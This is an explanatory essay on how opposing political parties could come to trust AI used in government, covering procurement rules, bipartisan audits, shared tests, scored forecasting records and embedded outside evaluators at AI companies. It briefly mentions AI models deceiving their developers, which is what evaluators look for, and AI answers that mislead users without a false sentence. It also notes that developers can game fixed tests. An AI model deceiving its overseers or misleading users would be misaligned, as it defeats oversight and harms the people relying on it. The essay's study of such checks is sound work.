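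The losing side can make this case more easily if it knows what the agency did. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about regulation, argues for disclosing AI use in rulemaking and suggests that people demand it in their public comments. But the EPA has refused to release its impact assessments for "high-impact" AI tools, and two groups appealed that refusal in September 2026, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026). The EPA doesn't classify its comment-summarizing pilot as high-impact, so even a successful appeal might reveal nothing about it.

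### Would the losing side accept the decision?

Experiments suggest that people object much more to AI making decisions on its own than to AI assisting the people who make them. In a German experiment with 572 people, Starke and Lünich (2020) described European Union decisions made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. Participants tended to see it as illegitimate for AI to decide alone, but they thought the process and its results were about as legitimate when politicians worked with AI as when politicians worked alone.

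A hearing can also make an AI judge seem fairer. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that Americans saw legal proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision people could interpret, and in some circumstances the AI court seemed no less fair than the human one. People preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, so evidence of accuracy might reduce the gap further.

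Neither experiment was designed to show whether opposing parties react differently. But a warning that ChatGPT favored the other party reduced Americans' support for policymakers' use of AI, so party probably matters once people have heard such an accusation. Party may still matter less than the outcome, just as fair procedures mattered less than the outcome in the Swedish experiments. People who lose may mention the AI mainly because it gives them something to complain about. An experiment could separate these reactions by telling Democrats and Republicans about the same ruling, varying who won and whether the judge used AI, and offering some of them a human review.

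### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", is the US government's main attempt to guarantee neutral AI. It sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

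Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Vendors show compliance mainly by handing over documents. At a minimum, an agency must request:

- the model's acceptable use policy
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested it
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

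Agencies can also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics, and for the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, struggled to turn the principles into a contract clause. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reports that a trade group told the GSA that contractors who merely operate someone else's model can't generally "guarantee model neutrality". The wording became stricter and then much looser, based on the description of the two drafts in Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised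 Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

| Version (2026) | What the contractor had to do |
|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the AI followed the principles |
| June draft | Ensure that it did |
| Final clause | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually |

The final AI contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) drops most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and it can suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and a formal rulemaking is to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

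The order still applied despite the looser clause. On October 20, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them template language for enforcing the principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

### A common standard or one party's standard?

Much of this could help opposing parties trust the same system. Few people in either party would object to truthful answers, admissions of uncertainty or a ban on hidden partisan instructions. Paired prompts test requests from the left and the right in the same way. A vendor that has to document its instructions can't easily change a model's politics in secret, and a future Democratic administration could ask for the same documents.

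But the order also takes a side. It forbids models to manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It names no dogma of the right, and many Democrats would not call DEI a dogma. The budget office's memo omits "such as DEI" when it restates the principle, which makes the memo read as more even-handed, but the order still contains the phrase. A Republican could see the problem by imagining an order from a Democratic president against "ideological dogmas such as Christian nationalism".

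Who enforces a standard may matter as much as its wording. Most Democrats now have little confidence in the government to regulate AI, so passing this administration's tests may make a model less credible to them. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue against a related Federal Trade Commission proposal on the grounds that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". That objection is stronger against rules for what companies may sell to the public than against rules for what the government buys, because the government, like any buyer, needs some way to choose.

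According to its title, the memo is meant to increase public trust, but it doesn't require agencies to publish the documents that vendors give them. Outsiders therefore don't get the kind of evidence O'Neill asks for. A Democrat who doubts an agency's judgment still has to rely on it to assess the vendor. A model could also pass every test for neutrality and still leave out a small group's comments because an official approved a poor list of themes.

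### What the Congressional Budget Office has

Congress has relied on the Congressional Budget Office since the 1970s to estimate what proposed laws would cost. The leaders of the House and Senate appoint its director, and the law requires them to choose without regard to party. In 2019 those leaders were a Democrat and a Republican, and they agreed on Phillip Swagel, an economist who had worked for George W. Bush. But when one party controls both chambers, its leaders can appoint a director without the other party's consent. An office that reviewed AI for Congress would have firmer support if the law required both parties to agree on its director.

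The CBO also publishes its methods, which makes it harder to change them quietly. In 2025, Senate Republicans measured their tax bill against a baseline that made extending expiring tax cuts appear to cost nothing. The CBO published the cost by its usual method too, so anyone could see how much the choice of baseline changed the estimate. Republicans called the office biased that year, and Democrats have disputed its estimates of what a higher minimum wage would do. Its neutral design hasn't prevented partisan attacks, but both parties still cite its numbers.

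Some of the Congressional Budget Office's errors eventually become obvious. In 2010, it projected that 21 million people would get health insurance through the Affordable Care Act's new marketplaces in 2016, and only about half as many did. The CBO regularly compares its economic and budget forecasts with what happened. An estimate of a law's effect is harder to check, because nobody can observe the same years without the law.

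A summary of public comments is easier to check than either, since most of the comments are public and nobody has to wait six years. If 1 percent of comments make an argument, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

A committee's Republican and Democratic staff could each read the same 300 comments and list the arguments before seeing the AI's summary. If both lists contain an argument that the summary lacks, the two sides have found an error, even if they disagree about the rule, the agency or the company that made the model.

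## How could trust in AI be made to follow its accuracy?

People can base their trust in an AI on its accuracy only if they can check that accuracy without relying on its maker's word. Proposals for letting them check range from partisan inspectors to published prompts. Forecasting records are the most developed, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right and neither party has to accept the other's values. In 2026, AI forecasters roughly caught up with skilled humans, but there is much less evidence that such a record would make partisans trust an AI more.

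### Inspectors from both parties

Forethought suggests maximizing the number of people who can trust at least one technically capable institution to check an AI. Institutions with different political affiliations could all examine the same system, or each could train its own truth-seeking AI and see whether the results converge.

A Republican who distrusts a chatbot probably can't judge the tests herself, but she can check that an institution on her side ran them. Suppose she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be fair or to favor Democrats. A Republican institute would approve a fair chatbot 80 percent of the time and a left-leaning one 10 percent of the time. If it approves this one, her confidence that the chatbot is fair should rise to

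(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89 percent.

A Democratic institute might approve a left-leaning chatbot 70 percent of the time because it wouldn't notice the slant, so the institute's approval would raise her confidence only to 53 percent.

Companies could game this by finding a compliant Republican institute. An institute could also reject every AI to please its donors, in which case its rejections would give no information about which AIs deserve trust. Expertise is also expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, though that money will fund many projects.

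The evidence is indirect. Republicans' ratings of news sites in the study of Twitter suspensions show that partisans can reach a conclusion awkward for their own side, but the study didn't test whether other Republicans would believe it.

### Tests that both sides write

Opposing institutions could also agree on questions, correct answers and a scoring rule before they see any AI's results, when neither knows whom the results will embarrass. Each side could check that the test included its own questions. The main drawback is the time it takes to negotiate. The two sides would also probably drop any question whose answer they couldn't agree on, so the test might cover the number of deportations last year but not their effect on wages.

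Developers can game a fixed test by training a model on its questions, so testers have to keep the questions secret and replace them after each round. A developer might also submit a better model than the one the public gets. Testers can prevent this by asking the questions through ordinary accounts.

Forethought proposes one test in which some people discuss a topic with the AI, others don't, and both groups take a quiz on related facts. Nobody has to grade the AI's answers. If the people who used the AI systematically do worse, it is misleading them, even if every sentence it wrote was true. This kind of test can catch a real problem, as shown by the 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT's help could leave people worse at recognizing false headlines.

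### Experts from both parties

For political questions that have no definitive correct answer, the company Forum AI wants experts to judge how well AI responds. Its article *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* argues that AI companies have commercial and ideological biases, and that governments shouldn't rule on individual answers. Forum AI sells the expert evaluation it recommends, and the article's author, Andy Hall, advises the company. Hall also helped measure how slanted Americans think AI is.

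Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes how experts from both parties explain what a good answer looks like and the company turns their explanations into criteria. The experts apply the criteria to real answers, and the company revises them until the experts' judgments are consistent. It then trains AI judges to follow the experts' reasoning, since people can't review millions of answers. The hardest cases go to the experts and the company's leadership.

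A partisan can check who is on such a panel, but to check its work she would need to know how often its Republicans and Democrats disagreed and how often the AI judges matched the experts' judgments. Forum AI's description of the method doesn't give these figures. The choice of experts could also be a problem, because people with distinguished careers in intelligence, journalism and foreign policy may belong to different parties and still share assumptions that many voters in both parties reject.

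An expert panel has one advantage over maximum equal approval, the rule that picks the answer both sides like equally. Forum AI wants models to be decisive when the evidence clearly points one way, so its judges could mark down an answer for false balance even if both sides liked it.

### Open prompts and identical answers

A developer can easily publish the standing instructions it gives a model. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, published the full prompt its bots use for yes-or-no questions. The prompt instructs the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Anyone can check it for partisan instructions, but finding none proves little by itself, because a model can also pick up a slant in training.

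The sources an AI cites are easier for ordinary readers to check. When Forum AI asked ChatGPT why the United States and Israel had bombed Iran, the whole answer relied on Al Jazeera's reporting, as anyone could see from the citations. Inspectors would learn more from logs of real conversations than from a few test questions, but the logs contain private information, so a developer would have to remove personal details or let inspectors read them on site.

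Another proposal is to require AI to give everyone the same answer on disputed facts. Forethought suggests a law against AI systematically telling different audiences directly contradictory things. Two neighbors from opposing parties could check for contradictions by asking the same question on their own phones, preferably several times.

Developers could obey a law against giving different users contradictory answers and still please both sides by varying the emphasis. In the Princeton study of ChatGPT's memory, the answers mostly differed in this way. Banning differences in emphasis would go too far, because a chatbot couldn't give a beginner a simpler explanation. A workable rule might require only that the main figures and the verdict on a claim be the same for every user. Accuracy would need a separate test, since everyone could get the same wrong answer. Forethought warns that laws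 against false statements by AI could themselves become political tools.

### Forecasts that anyone can score

If an AI forecasts an 80 percent chance that something will happen by June, a skeptic can wait until June to see whether it does. She doesn't have to trust the AI or its maker, as long as she accepts the official account of what happened.

One forecast shows very little, so forecasters use a scoring rule to combine many. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus's comparison of two forecasters comes to

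score = 100 × ln(*a* / *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the AI and its human rival gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the AI says there is an 80 percent chance that a town's rents will rise by more than 5 percent next year, and a human says 60 percent. If rents do rise that much, the AI scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.6) ≈ +29. If they don't, the AI gave the actual outcome 20 percent and the human gave it 40, so the AI scores 100 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ −69.

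The rule rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance is 70 percent and the AI says so, it will score about +2 on average against the same human, but if it exaggerates to 90 percent, it will average −13. An AI that skewed its forecasts toward what one party hoped for would lose points over time.

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters. In spring 2026, the ten best bots faced ten professionals on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score in each season.

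| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 is like giving 49 percent to something that happened when the professionals gave it 60. By summer 2026, the difference between the teams was far too small to distinguish from chance, although the four best individual forecasters were still human. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a different test. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events.)

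The two teams may still differ somewhat in skill. In spring, the bots' true score plausibly lay between −4.9 and +2.4. Narrowing that range to plus or minus one point would take about 1,300 questions.

A company could make its forecasting record look better than it is by entering 100 bots and advertising the luckiest, or by publishing only its successes. To guard against luck, Metaculus chooses the bot team by its results on one set of questions and compares it with professional forecasters on another. It also hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. The comparison takes modest resources, with $50,000 in prizes for bot makers in spring, plus the professionals' time.

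An AI with a good overall record could still be biased on a few political questions, so a joint test should check for this. Suppose the two parties pick 100 unrelated questions, each with one outcome that would please Republicans. If an AI gives those outcomes a 60 percent chance on average and only 50 of them happen, it has overestimated how often Republicans would get the outcome they like. An unbiased forecaster would miss by that much by chance about one time in 20.

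Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes closest to a public record of this kind. The group, which monitors American democracy, published forecasts from experts, Metaculus users and AI systems from three companies, along with the AI systems' reasoning. Readers can see which questions now have an answer, but the forecasts date from different days, so they are hard to compare exactly.

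### Questions that no event can settle

No event will show whether abortion should be legal or whether a compromise on rents was fair. Estimates of a law's effect can't be scored either, because nobody can observe the same town without the law. A forecast of Warren County's population in 2050 can be scored, but too late to help anyone deciding in 2026 where to build a road.

Even when an AI's forecast can be scored, both sides have to accept the reported outcome. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report and claimed the numbers were rigged. If one party rejects the official statistics, scoring an unemployment forecast can't resolve much of the disagreement. The parties would need to agree in advance on whose figures to use.

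An AI's record of accurate answers to questions that can be checked can support trust in its answers to related questions. An AI that predicts inflation well has shown some ability to weigh economic evidence, which is a reason to consult it about the effects of a tax cut, but not to adopt its view of what a fair tax would be.

### Would partisans care about the record?

The most relevant experiment is discouraging. In *Epistemic Spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), participants learned about other people's political opinions and how well those people sorted shapes into categories. They wrongly concluded that people who shared their politics were better at the task, and tended to choose them for advice on sorting more shapes, with money at stake. If politics can affect who seems good at sorting shapes, it can probably also distort judgments about an AI's record on elections.

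Other evidence is more hopeful. Both parties still trust the National Weather Service, whose forecasts anyone can check, though the forecasts rarely touch on politics. Experts can also change their minds, as Robert de Neufville did. In 2025 he wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says it is now close, citing results like those above. However, he works with an AI forecasting company, and his political party had no stake in the answer.

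An experiment could test whether a good forecasting record leads people to trust an AI across party lines. It could show Democrats and Republicans an AI's scored forecasts, randomly varying how good the record was and which party the AI seemed to favor. Participants could then bet on new questions with or without its help. If a good record made people rely on an AI that seemed to favor the other party, the case for publishing such records would be much stronger.

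### Who audits the auditors?

Most people will never inspect an AI or its records, so they will have to rely on someone who does. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave several outside organizations unusual access to their systems. These evaluators mainly look for dangers such as models deceiving their developers, rather than political slant. But anyone investigating slant would need similar access and could face similar limits.

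Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see more than the public can, and they publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

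| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in categories set in advance, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
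| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto findings | What employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Redactions can remove most of the evidence a skeptic would want to see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. By contrast, the redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

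Critics also think the access OpenAI gives evaluators is too narrow. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

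Evaluators' independence is also disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR disclosed those ties itself, and in May it judged that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR is evidently willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but we don't know what it would do if disagreeing threatened its access.

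Funding creates another conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will directly fund evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, which is also the largest customer for its coding tool Claude Code. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Transluce avoids part of the problem by accepting no payment from OpenAI. On political questions, government funding might let the party in power control the budget of the people checking for bias.

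The best check on an auditor is probably a second auditor who can repeat the work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She also warned that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If no one can repeat an audit, the auditors can still publish the terms on which they worked. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. A Democratic or Republican group could do the same when it tests a model for political slant.

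### One shared system or several rivals?

The best argument for a single shared system is that opponents discuss the same text. If a county's Democrats and Republicans read the same summary, either side can point out an omission, and the correction benefits everyone. Inspectors can also concentrate on one system. When people choose among rival systems, many pick one that suits them, as most liberals and conservatives did when offered two politically slanted fact-checking chatbots.

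The best argument for rivals is that when they agree, people on each side have evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the other's AI. Suppose one AI built by Democrats and another built by Republicans are each right about 80 percent of yes-or-no claims, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94 percent.

If two AI systems are each right 80 percent of the time but always make the same errors, their agreement adds no evidence, and the chance that their shared answer is right stays at 80 percent. Competing developers have a motive to expose mistakes in each other's systems, which makes it harder for a mediocre system to become permanent just because everyone already uses it.

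Real AI systems are somewhere between these extremes, because they learn from much of the same text. One bot maker in the Metaculus tournament added Grok to a group of models partly because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'. The tournament results also suggest that combining a few strong systems works better than combining many. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, though the difference could be due to chance. In summer, Wilson reports, all 274 bots together scored −12.1, far worse than the ten best.

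A county could publish one AI summary of public comments for everyone and invite each party to check it with an AI it chooses. Staff can correct any omission that both parties' systems find. If only one system finds an omission, residents can read the relevant comments and judge for themselves.
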